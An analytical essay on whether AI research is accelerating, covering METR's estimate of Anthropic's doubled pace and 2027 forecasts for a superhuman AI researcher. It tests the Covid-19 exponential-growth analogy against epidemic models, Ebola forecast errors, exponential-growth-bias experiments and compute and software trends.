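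There is disagreement over how much less overall progress speeds up than staff productivity. When its staff were reporting fourfold productivity, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would require about ten times that uplift, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this estimate, and argues that a 40-fold speed-up of labour would do much more than double progress.

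In spring 2026 there was little public evidence of the loop. On AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend, about five months of progress at the usual 13.6 points a year. But Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the trend and scored lower than Mythos. Benjamin Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain.

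### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided much better evidence in November. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, examining internal data and holding about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). This estimate applies to well-specified tasks.

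The main published evidence comes from AECI. Anthropic's scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, one year brings about two years of progress at the old pace. If equal steps on the index correspond to equal multiples of the time horizon, as they roughly did on Epoch AI's version, doubling the pace halves the time the horizon takes to double.

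The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative choices in the analysis, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

The result also depends on models that the public cannot use. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that three of these finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at the released models could still argue that there was one jump at Mythos and no other change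 of pace.

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, although other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them with little thought and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

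At least for Anthropic, METR's estimate contradicts the prediction that progress would slow in 2026 as reinforcement learning took up more compute. The estimate is weaker evidence that the pace will keep rising, because a company that sped up once and then held steady could show the same average over a year. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and was not confident. It also warned that AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make even ordinary progress afterward look like acceleration.

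### From METR's estimate to a forecast for 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project used it to forecast when AI would take over AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI gives about the same number (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In August, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

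The group forecast when there would be a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. It used several methods, most of which simply extend a recent trend.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
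| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in research speed from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

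All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The estimate from research taste reaches 2027 by continuing the recent pace in a straight line, without assuming any further acceleration. The group's date therefore depends less on shrinking doubling times than it did in the 2025 model. It depends more on whether METR measured the pace correctly and on how far today's models are from the best human researchers.

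Several of the methods use the same reports from Anthropic's staff or METR's estimate, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. The full model is especially sensitive to METR's estimate. Very few of its simulations had predicted a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, so those that pass the filter have unusually aggressive assumptions. If Anthropic's total speed-up is 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's share of it is only about 1.2 (1.3^0.8). The group assumes that speed-up for May in one version of the calculation, and requiring it makes the predicted date later.

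Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move to earlier dates, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are now overreacting, but he also thinks forecasters should have made much of this change months earlier, because of what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own pace.

### Google DeepMind's contrary report and the missing evidence

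Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) describes an internal capability index that had risen steadily. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

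Both reports could be right, because the companies may use AI differently and they measure progress on different indexes. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers' models would also fit a smaller speed-up outside Anthropic. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes an interview, published on 29 November, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He meant AI helping to build its successors, not AI working without people. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, but this one makes the October report a poor reason to rule out a speed-up at Google.

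Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate either. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which would help show whether the acceleration can continue. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public must rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

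Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he defended them by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

Anthropic's earlier public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that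 the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

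## How far the comparison with Covid-19 holds

Schrittwieser and Shumer compare both the growth of AI and people's reaction to it with early 2020, when Covid-19 infections kept doubling and most people failed to see what that meant. Epidemiologists know why infections double and have checked how far ahead they can forecast their spread, and psychologists have measured how badly people judge exponential growth. Their results support some parts of the comparison much better than others.

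### Why infections grow exponentially and then stop

The standard epidemic model divides a population into people who are still susceptible to a disease, people who are infected and can pass it on, and people who have recovered or died. Epidemiologists call it the SIR model, for susceptible, infected and recovered. Let N be the population, S the number of susceptible people and I the number of infected people. If everyone else were susceptible, each infected person would infect b others a day. A fraction c of infected people recover or die each day. The number of infected people then changes each day by

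I × (b × S/N − c)

When a new virus arrives, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the bracket hardly changes. Infections therefore grow exponentially at a constant rate, b − c, and the doubling time is ln 2 / (b − c), where ln 2 ≈ 0.693. *The challenges of modeling and forecasting the spread of COVID-19* reports such early growth in several countries.

Growth has to end because every infection leaves one fewer person susceptible. Suppose infections double every three days and people stay infectious for ten days on average. Then c is 0.1, b − c is 0.231, and b is 0.331. The table shows how the doubling time changes as the virus spreads.

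| Share of people who have caught the virus | Doubling time of current infections |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 3.0 days |
| 10% | 3.5 days |
| 25% | 4.7 days |
| 50% | 10.6 days |
| 70% | Growth stops |

In a country of 10 million people with 1,000 infected, uninterrupted doubling would lead to 16 million infected people after six weeks, which is more than the whole population. In the model, a tenth of the population has caught the virus after about four weeks, and growth in cases still shows little sign of slowing. Growth stops only about two weeks later. But someone who knew the size of the population and how the virus spread could have predicted the end of growth before it was visible in the data.

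Even early growth is exponential only if infected people mix freely with everyone else. In reality they mostly infect family and colleagues, and those small groups soon run out of people to infect. Others become more careful once they hear about the disease. Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, allow for this with a more flexible formula:

new cases per day = r × C^p

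Here C is the number of cases so far, r sets the speed of growth, and p is between 0 and 1. Growth is exponential if p is 1 and slower if p is lower. Chowell and Viboud report values of p above 0.85 for the 1918 influenza pandemic in San Francisco, between about 0.4 and 0.7 for Zika in Colombia, and about 0.6 on average for local Ebola outbreaks in West Africa.

Even when p is only slightly below 1, an exponential forecast can be far too high. With one initial case, r = 0.4 and p = 0.96, the formula gives 217 cases after 15 days and about 18,000 after 30. An exponential curve fitted to the initial case and the 15-day figure would predict about 47,000 cases after 30 days, 2.6 times the formula's figure.

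### AI has no known equivalent of the people left to infect

In an epidemic, infected people cause the new infections, so growth is naturally proportional to the number already infected. AI researchers have no equally well understood equation for AI progress. METR's trend line summarises past results without explaining why the time horizon should grow by a constant factor. The nearest equivalent to infection is the use of AI to build better AI, but the trend began years before AI did much of that work, so its main causes must be human spending and invention.

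AI also has no known counterpart to S, the number of people left to infect, so no one can count what is running out or calculate how long the trend can last. This makes it harder to argue for a ceiling, but it also makes the trend less trustworthy than early Covid-19 growth.

John Coogan of the technology show TBPN makes a related objection to the comparison in *AI Is Not Covid*. He points out that Covid-19 cases followed a logistic curve. About a billion people reported infections, and that number could never grow tenfold because there are only 8 billion people on Earth. For AI, he considers energy as the limit, and estimates that AI could use about 10¹⁵ times as much energy as it does now before it used everything the sun produces.

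That would allow 50 doublings, or 29 years at seven months each, if every doubling of ability needed a doubling of energy. But nobody knows whether it does, and a shortage of money, chips or ideas could stop growth much sooner. Coogan's limit is too far away to help forecast the next few years.

His point about the logistic curve doesn't refute Schrittwieser either. In February 2020, infections could still double many times before reaching their ceiling, and people who dismissed the virus because all epidemics end were badly wrong about what would happen the next month.

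### How well forecasters predicted Covid-19

During March 2020, confirmed infections in the United States rose from a few dozen to 200,000. If they started at 50, they doubled 12 times, or once every 2.6 days. Wider testing probably explains part of the increase, but people who extended the curve at the start of the month were right to expect a very large outbreak within weeks.

The same method soon stopped working. If infections had continued to double every three days from 200,000 at the end of March, all 330 million Americans would have caught the virus by early May.

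The best record of later forecasts comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched it in April 2020 to collect predictions from many teams. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (2022), Cramer, Ray and colleagues scored 28 models that predicted weekly deaths between late April 2020 and October 2021. Their scores therefore leave out the first weeks of rapid growth, and many of the models did more than extend a trend.

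Forecasts of Covid-19 deaths made four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than those made one week ahead. Two teams forecast deaths in every state 20 weeks ahead, and their errors were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week, mainly because their models did not allow enough for new increases in deaths. Long-range Covid-19 forecasts therefore failed partly by predicting too little growth, not only by extending exponential curves too far.

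The Hub's best forecast combined all the eligible models. For the first four weeks, it had 39% less error than a baseline forecast that deaths would stay at their latest level.

Cases were harder to predict than deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) examined 9.7 million forecasts of cases one to four weeks ahead. At the state level, only seven of 22 teams did better than a baseline that repeated the latest week's number. When cases were rising in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell within the teams' 95% prediction intervals. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021.

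Most professional teams forecasting Covid-19 predicted too few cases while cases were rising and too many while they were falling. They were also most likely to predict an increase when cases were already at their peak. These results give some support both to people who think forecasters underestimate AI progress while it is growing quickly and to people who think forecasters could fail to see when that growth is about to end.

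It may be fairer to compare forecasts by the number of doublings they cover than by calendar time. With a seven-month doubling time, an AI forecast for one to three years ahead covers 1.7 to 5.1 doublings. Covid-19 was doubling every three days in March 2020, so it went through that many in 5 to 15 days. By this measure, AI forecasts for the next few years are short-range.

This is reassuring only if trends tend to end after a certain number of doublings. If outside events such as a lockdown or a loss of funding end them, there is much more time for that to happen in three years than in 15 days.

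### The Ebola forecast that was far too high

In September 2014, Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone were together doubling about every 20 days. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, a CDC study, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues calculated that if this continued without further intervention, the two countries would have 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases.

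The epidemic ended with 28,610 reported cases, including those in Guinea, according to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017). The fairer comparison is with the forecast of 550,000, which also left out unreported cases and was still about 19 times too high. People often use the 1.4 million instead, but that figure includes unreported cases.

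Meltzer and colleagues fitted their model to data up to late August. When they first checked it, its estimates for mid-September were within 9% of the reported numbers, but that check covered less than one doubling. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) made a much longer comparison, using reported cases up to 27 December 2014.

| Country | Projected cases | Reported cases |
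|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | 7,600 | 9,409 |

The Liberian projection was 28 times too high. It assumed about 6.4 doublings after 9 September, but reported cases doubled only 1.7 times. The projection for Sierra Leone was slightly too low, even though it came from the same model.

In their study for the CDC, Meltzer and colleagues did not predict that a million people would get Ebola. They wrote that the higher numbers would become very unlikely as governments expanded treatment and isolation. They also warned that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months, though theirs ran for almost five. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) explains that health workers had since built treatment units, supplied home care kits and taught communities how to avoid infection. Chowell and colleagues think the alarming forecasts probably helped to bring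 about this response, which would be part of the reason the forecast was wrong.

But intervention can't explain the whole error. In Guéckédou, the district of Guinea where the epidemic probably began, growth was already slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large-scale response. More than 70% of infections may have passed between relatives, and the virus soon runs out of people to infect within a household. Chowell and colleagues conclude that most models overestimated the epidemic partly because they left out these family clusters and changes in behaviour.

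Another model was wrong in a similar way. *Ebola Cases and Health System Demand in Liberia* projected a median of 130,862 cases by the end of 2014 if conditions stayed as they were. A quarter of its simulations gave fewer than 44,560 cases, but even 44,560 was more than five times the reported number.

A frightening forecast may affect AI differently from an epidemic. A forecast of more Ebola cases gives almost everyone a reason to stop the growth. A forecast of more capable AI gives some people a reason to slow it down, but it gives investors and rival companies a reason to spend more. An AI forecast could therefore help bring about the progress it predicts, as well as help prevent it.

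### Choosing Covid-19 after the fact

Covid-19 is an obvious comparison because it became a pandemic, and outbreaks that died out are much easier to forget. Chowell and colleagues show that four earlier Ebola outbreaks in Congo and Uganda levelled off after only three or four rounds of transmission. They also found that Google searches for "exponential Ebola" surged as cases rose in 2014 and collapsed soon after the epidemic peaked.

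An outbreak chosen at random in its first weeks gives less reason to expect a disaster than Covid-19 does in hindsight. A fair estimate of how often early growth continues would have to include the outbreaks that faded. Neither Schrittwieser nor Shumer offers such an estimate.

Still, AI in 2026 doesn't closely resemble an outbreak in its first weeks. The small Ebola outbreaks slowed after a few doublings at most. The West African epidemic had grown from 49 to 3,685 cases by the end of August 2014, a little over six doublings, and reported cases then doubled only three more times. The AI time horizon doubled more than 14 times between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

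This long record is a better reason to take the trend seriously than the resemblance to Covid-19, but it doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue. The Ebola epidemic began to slow soon after its sixth doubling, just as news reports were spreading the idea that its growth was exponential.

### Experiments on exponential growth bias

In a 1975 experiment on how people judge exponential growth, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed students an index of pollution that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148. The students had to predict its value five years later. If the index keeps multiplying by about 2.7 each year, the answer is about 22,000.

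People usually answer far too low. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that in earlier results people expected the numbers to keep multiplying but used much too small a factor, as if the growth rate were a fifth of its real value or less. At a fifth of the rate, the pollution index would reach only about 400. The paper also reports that showing people more of the series doesn't help.

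Researchers used Covid-19 to test the bias on something people cared about. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), Lammers, Crusius and Gast report three online studies they ran with Americans in the second half of March 2020.

In the first study, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth, by 45.7% on average. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals. The underestimates may partly reflect how closely people followed the news, since someone who didn't know the daily figures might also have guessed too little growth.

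In the third study, Lammers and colleagues avoided this problem by telling all participants the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days. Participants then estimated how many cases there would be after 15 days. Half of them first estimated the number for days 3, 6, 9 and 12. Their final estimates were 173% higher than the other half's, and they were more supportive of social distancing. In the second study, a short warning that people tend to overlook accelerating growth had also increased support. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, a German research note, likewise argues that brief teaching can reduce the bias and win support for such measures.

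People's estimates of exponential growth depend heavily on how the question is worded. In late March 2020, Schonger and Sele asked 459 students at Swiss universities about a country with 974 infections (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020). If infections grew by 26% a day, which means doubling every three days, there would be about 1 million after 30 days. Each student saw one version of the problem and had to answer without a calculator.

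| What the students saw | What they had to estimate | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% growth a day | Cases after 30 days | 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every three days | Cases after 30 days | 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% growth a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 days | 30 days | 42% |
| Doubling every three days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 days | 30 days | 21% |

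Adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day would give about 8,600, not far from the median answer of 15,000. But when asked how long it would take to reach a million cases, the median student was exactly right. People can therefore get a much better sense of exponential growth by thinking in doubling times and dates.

Logarithmic charts can also help people forecast exponential growth. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked for the number of cases on day 30. The volunteers underestimated growth most on a linear chart whose axis left room for a much larger outbreak. They did better on a logarithmic chart, where their estimates were about right when cases grew by an average of 31% a day.

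### Whether AI sceptics are making the same mistake

These experiments make it likely that many people underestimate where a steady seven-month doubling time would lead. But none of them tested beliefs about AI, and they measured how well people extend a trend rather than whether they expect it to continue. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) used a question that began "If nothing will stop this decreasing trend", so participants had to assume the trend would continue and work out where it would lead. Most informed AI sceptics doubt that the AI trend will continue.

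Exponential growth bias is fairly easy to distinguish from doubt that the trend will continue. Suppose an AI has a 12-hour time horizon that doubles every seven months. After three years, the horizon will be about 35 times as long, or roughly two and a half months of full-time work. Someone who thinks continued doubling would produce a horizon of only a few days is probably showing this bias. Someone who gets the arithmetic right but expects the doubling to stop disagrees about AI, and a lesson on exponential growth gives them no reason to change their mind.

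Most of the critics who analyse METR's data belong in the second group. They fit exponential curves themselves and read the trend from a logarithmic chart with a stated doubling time, the format in which people make the fewest mistakes. The bias better explains why a casual user who sees a chatbot fail concludes that it won't matter.

Outside an experiment, someone who underestimates exponential growth can make a better forecast than a model that extends it. The CDC's Ebola model estimated 2,618 cases in Liberia for 9 September 2014 and 226,000 for late December. Someone who cut that growth rate to a fifth, as participants in the classic experiments did, would have predicted about 6,400. The reported number was 8,012, so this forecast would have been far closer than the model's, though the person would have had no good reason for making it.

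Schonger and Sele (2021), who study the bias, mention in a footnote to *Intuition and exponential growth* that real growth of this kind usually has a limit, so a logistic curve may be more suitable over the long run.

### AI has to be adopted

A virus infects people whether or not they want it and can make them ill within days, whereas AI affects most jobs only after someone decides to use it. Coogan therefore expects bottlenecks and time to adjust, even if AI itself keeps improving exponentially. He thinks ordinary life will change in a series of S-shaped steps.

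Coogan also doubts that most people needed Shumer's warning in February 2026. AI might give a surgeon he knows cheaper booking software, but patients still want a human surgeon to operate. A teacher might have to compete with more distracting videos, but parents aren't ready to leave their children with a robot. During the pandemic almost anyone could fall ill, so it made sense to warn everyone. He expects AI to affect people much less evenly, starting with those who work close to software.

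Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier object more to the fear the comparison creates. In a February 2026 reply to Shumer in *Fortune*, they agree that AI can do long and complex tasks very quickly, but they describe it as a tool that people direct, not an epidemic they have to wait out. Shumer worries that a small number of people are shaping the future, yet he builds whole apps by describing them in plain English, which anyone can do. Chilson and Frazier also fear that talk of a pandemic will push politicians to restrict a useful technology. They would prefer a tax credit for training workers to use AI.

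This is a good objection to Shumer's tone, but it doesn't make his forecast less likely. People can also be affected by AI without choosing to use it, because their employer may decide to adopt it or may have to after a competitor does. Workers may have no more control over this than people exposed to a virus, though they have more time to prepare.

The comparison is also weak because programmers' experience with AI is poorer evidence about other office workers than Italy's outbreak was about Britain. In March 2020, people in Britain could see what might happen to them by looking at Italy, where the virus had started spreading earlier. Shumer treats programming as a similar early case, about a year ahead of other office work. But the virus worked in much the same way in both countries, while occupations differ in ways that matter for AI. For example, a programmer can run a test to check the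 AI's work, which a lawyer or a manager often can't do.

### The missing economic effects

By late 2026, some people who accepted the forecasts of AI capability were asking why life had changed so little. In November, the writer Richard Hanania separated the prediction that AI would improve very quickly from the prediction that it would transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly been right. He writes that this "makes the lack of disruptive change even more puzzling", and asks where the economic growth and job losses are.

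Hanania's question is a serious problem for the Covid-19 comparison as Shumer used it. In early 2020, daily life changed within about three weeks. Nine months after Shumer's essay, Hanania could still reasonably ask when AI's radical effects would arrive.

National statistics can't easily settle the question. Coogan pointed to the US jobs report published in February 2026, which showed 130,000 new jobs when economists had expected 65,000. That is evidence against a sudden collapse in employment. But he noted that healthcare and social assistance were holding up the economy, and hiring in those fields could hide losses in office jobs. Total employment could also keep growing while companies stopped recruiting junior staff. A useful test would have to track white-collar occupations separately and compare those where AI is most capable with the rest.

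Gross domestic product (GDP) is also hard to interpret, because building data centres can raise it before AI makes anyone more productive. A small gain in productivity would be hard to notice among all the other causes of growth. If AI added 0.1% to output this year and its contribution doubled every year, it would add 0.8% after three years and 6.4% after six. A large effect could therefore start out too small to notice, but this example is not evidence that AI's contribution is doubling.

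The main reply to Hanania is that economic effects lag behind capability, and there are good reasons to expect this. On GDPval's tasks, a model saved an expert time only once it succeeded on more than 27% of them, so years of earlier progress would have brought no benefit. Many employers also need reliability well above 50%, which AI reaches later. After that, companies still have to reorganise work, and employees have to learn when to trust the results. Shumer allowed one to five years for AI to overtake office workers, so a first year with little economic effect doesn't refute him.

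Covid-19 also had a delay between cause and effect, because deaths came some time after infections. A low number of deaths early in an outbreak was therefore weak evidence that the outbreak was small. But epidemiologists understood the delay well enough to use it in forecasts. Lopez and colleagues suggest that deaths were easier to forecast than cases partly because models could use recent cases to predict them.

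No one has an equally reliable way to convert a longer time horizon into a number of jobs or an amount of economic growth. Without one, people can always explain missing effects by saying they haven't arrived yet. That explanation would be stronger if people specified when the effects should appear and which occupations should change first. Programming is the obvious place to start, because AI is most capable there and companies have adopted it fastest. If programmers' output, pay and hiring changed little over several years of heavy AI use, it would be hard to keep attributing the missing effects to a delay.

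### What a low starting point can hide

The comparison is strongest as a warning against dismissing something that grows quickly because it is still small. The warning matters most when preparation takes a long time. Meltzer and colleagues modelled an Ebola epidemic in which health workers gradually moved 70% of patients into treatment units. If this began on 23 September 2014, new cases would peak at 1,335 a day. If it began a month later, they would peak at 4,178 a day. After another month's delay, there would be 10,184 new cases a day by the end of the modelled period.

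Those numbers depended on the same growth assumptions as the projection that proved far too high. They were still a good reason to act early, because no one could know in September that growth would slow, and waiting to find out could have been disastrous.

The same reasoning applies to AI, on a longer timescale. If a government needs two years to change its training programmes, and the time horizon doubles every seven months, the new programmes will start when the horizon is about 11 times as long as when planning began. Planning only for today's systems would be a mistake if the trend continues. The history of Covid-19 can't be used to estimate how likely that is, which depends on evidence about AI.

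## What drives the trend and what could slow it

Forecasters can extend a trend more safely when they know its causes and can check whether those causes will last. The main inputs to AI progress are compute for training models, compute for answering queries, better algorithms and data, and researchers' work. Each can run short for a different reason.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Most of the available growth rates come from Epoch AI. Many of those below are from its *Trends in AI* (2026), and the rest are from separate studies.

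| Input | Growth |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train the largest language models | 5-fold a year since 2020 |
| All compute used by OpenAI | About 4-fold a year from 2023 to 2025 |
| Total computing power of newly sold AI chips | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.5-fold a year since 2023 |
| Capacity for running AI agents | 4.6-fold in one year |
| Software efficiency | About 10-fold a year (plausibly 2- to 50-fold) |
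| OpenAI's staff | 1.6-fold a year |

Higher spending explains most of the growth in training compute. The cost of training the largest models has risen 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year. Together, these increases multiply training compute roughly fivefold a year. If spending stayed flat, better chips alone would increase it by only about 50% a year.

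According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity for running agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold in the same year. Developers can use this capacity to serve more customers or to let a model work longer on each task. Working longer takes more inference compute, which is the compute used while answering. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that extra inference compute has brought sharply diminishing returns on METR's tasks.

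Software efficiency is the hardest input to measure. It grows tenfold if developers can reach the same capability with a tenth of the training compute. An older Epoch AI study of 231 language models found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running models fell about threefold a year, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. The tenfold figure is a rough best guess from February 2026 by Epoch AI's Anson Ho, and it includes reasoning training. He suspects that most of the gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms.

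The growth in OpenAI's staff doesn't include the research that AI now does, and no one has a comparable growth rate for that research. As one sign of AI's role, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed a very large piece of work rose from about 2% to 8% in a year.

### Why growing compute could produce a straight line

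Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer an explanation for the straight line on METR's chart. In simplified form, their model is

horizon = k × (A × C)^γ

Here C is training compute, A is software efficiency, k is a constant, and γ sets how strongly the horizon responds to both. Taking logarithms gives log horizon = log k + γ(log A + log C). If A and C each multiply by a constant factor every year, log horizon rises by the same amount every year, so the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

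To estimate γ, Whitfill and colleagues compared small and large models from the same family, because developers train them in nearly the same way. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families and inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. They estimated γ at about 0.45, which means that ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. If training compute grows fivefold a year, this estimate can be used to predict the horizon's doubling time for each rate of software progress.

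| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Predicted doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8.0 months |
| 2.8-fold | 6.9 months |
| 10-fold | 4.7 months |
| 50-fold | 3.3 months |

Epoch AI's older estimate of 2.8-fold for software implies a doubling time almost exactly equal to METR's seven months, and Ho's tenfold guess implies one close to the faster pace since 2023. The known inputs are therefore large enough to explain the trend. But the software estimates vary so widely that almost any recent doubling time would have fitted them.

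Whitfill and colleagues assume that software improves because researchers run experiments, which also need compute. In their model, slower growth in compute therefore slows software progress too, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months when compute grows fourfold a year. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the doubling time would be 10.6 months. It would be 14 months if compute grew twofold a year, and about two years if compute grew only as fast as chip performance per dollar.

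OpenAI's own projections in 2025 implied that its compute growth would slow from about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues used these projections to move their forecast of a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% success the delay was seven years. Measurements in 2026 have already weakened the 50% forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, which was 3.8 doublings short of a month. Even if horizons doubled only every seven months, they would reach a month in spring 2028, about when the slowdown was due to begin. A later slowdown would mostly delay longer horizons and higher reliability.

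The evidence for the model is limited. A single slope fits the 30 data points well, but the points level off somewhat among the largest AI models. If that continues, each increase in compute will extend the horizon less than the model predicts, and the delays will be longer. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI researchers keep improving software without more compute. When Whitfill and colleagues added human staff as an input, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

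Recent progress has also depended less on training compute than the model suggests. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into reasoning training on a smaller model. Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up.

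### Small errors on long tasks

Why should the horizon respond to compute in this way? Fogelson and colleagues describe a possible reason. Suppose a task consists of n independent steps, an AI fails each step with probability ε, and any failure ruins the whole task. The AI then finishes with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the number of steps at which it succeeds half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69 / ε

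An AI that fails 1% of steps has a 50% horizon of 69 steps. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles the horizon to 138 steps, and each further halving doubles it again. Errors usually fall by a constant factor each time compute grows by a constant factor, so exponential growth in compute leads to exponential growth in the horizon.

The step-by-step account explains the shape of METR's trend better than its speed. In this account, the horizon doubles when the error halves, which takes about 90 times as much training compute under a standard formula for how language models improve with scale. If compute grew fivefold a year, the horizon would double only every 2.8 years. In the Llama and Qwen models, doubling the horizon took only about 4.6 times as much compute. The account also puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues measured a quarter to a sixth. The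 account leaves out that real tasks differ in difficulty and that an AI can often notice and repair a mistake.

If the step-by-step account is roughly right, the trend can continue without a new discovery for every doubling, but only if compute or software efficiency keeps multiplying. Adding the same number of chips each year wouldn't be enough.

### Limits on scaling to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI examined four limits on training compute: electricity, chips, data and the time needed for a training run. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations would probably be feasible by 2030. The increase in compute over GPT-4 would be about the same multiple as the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI expected electricity to become the limit first, followed by chips.

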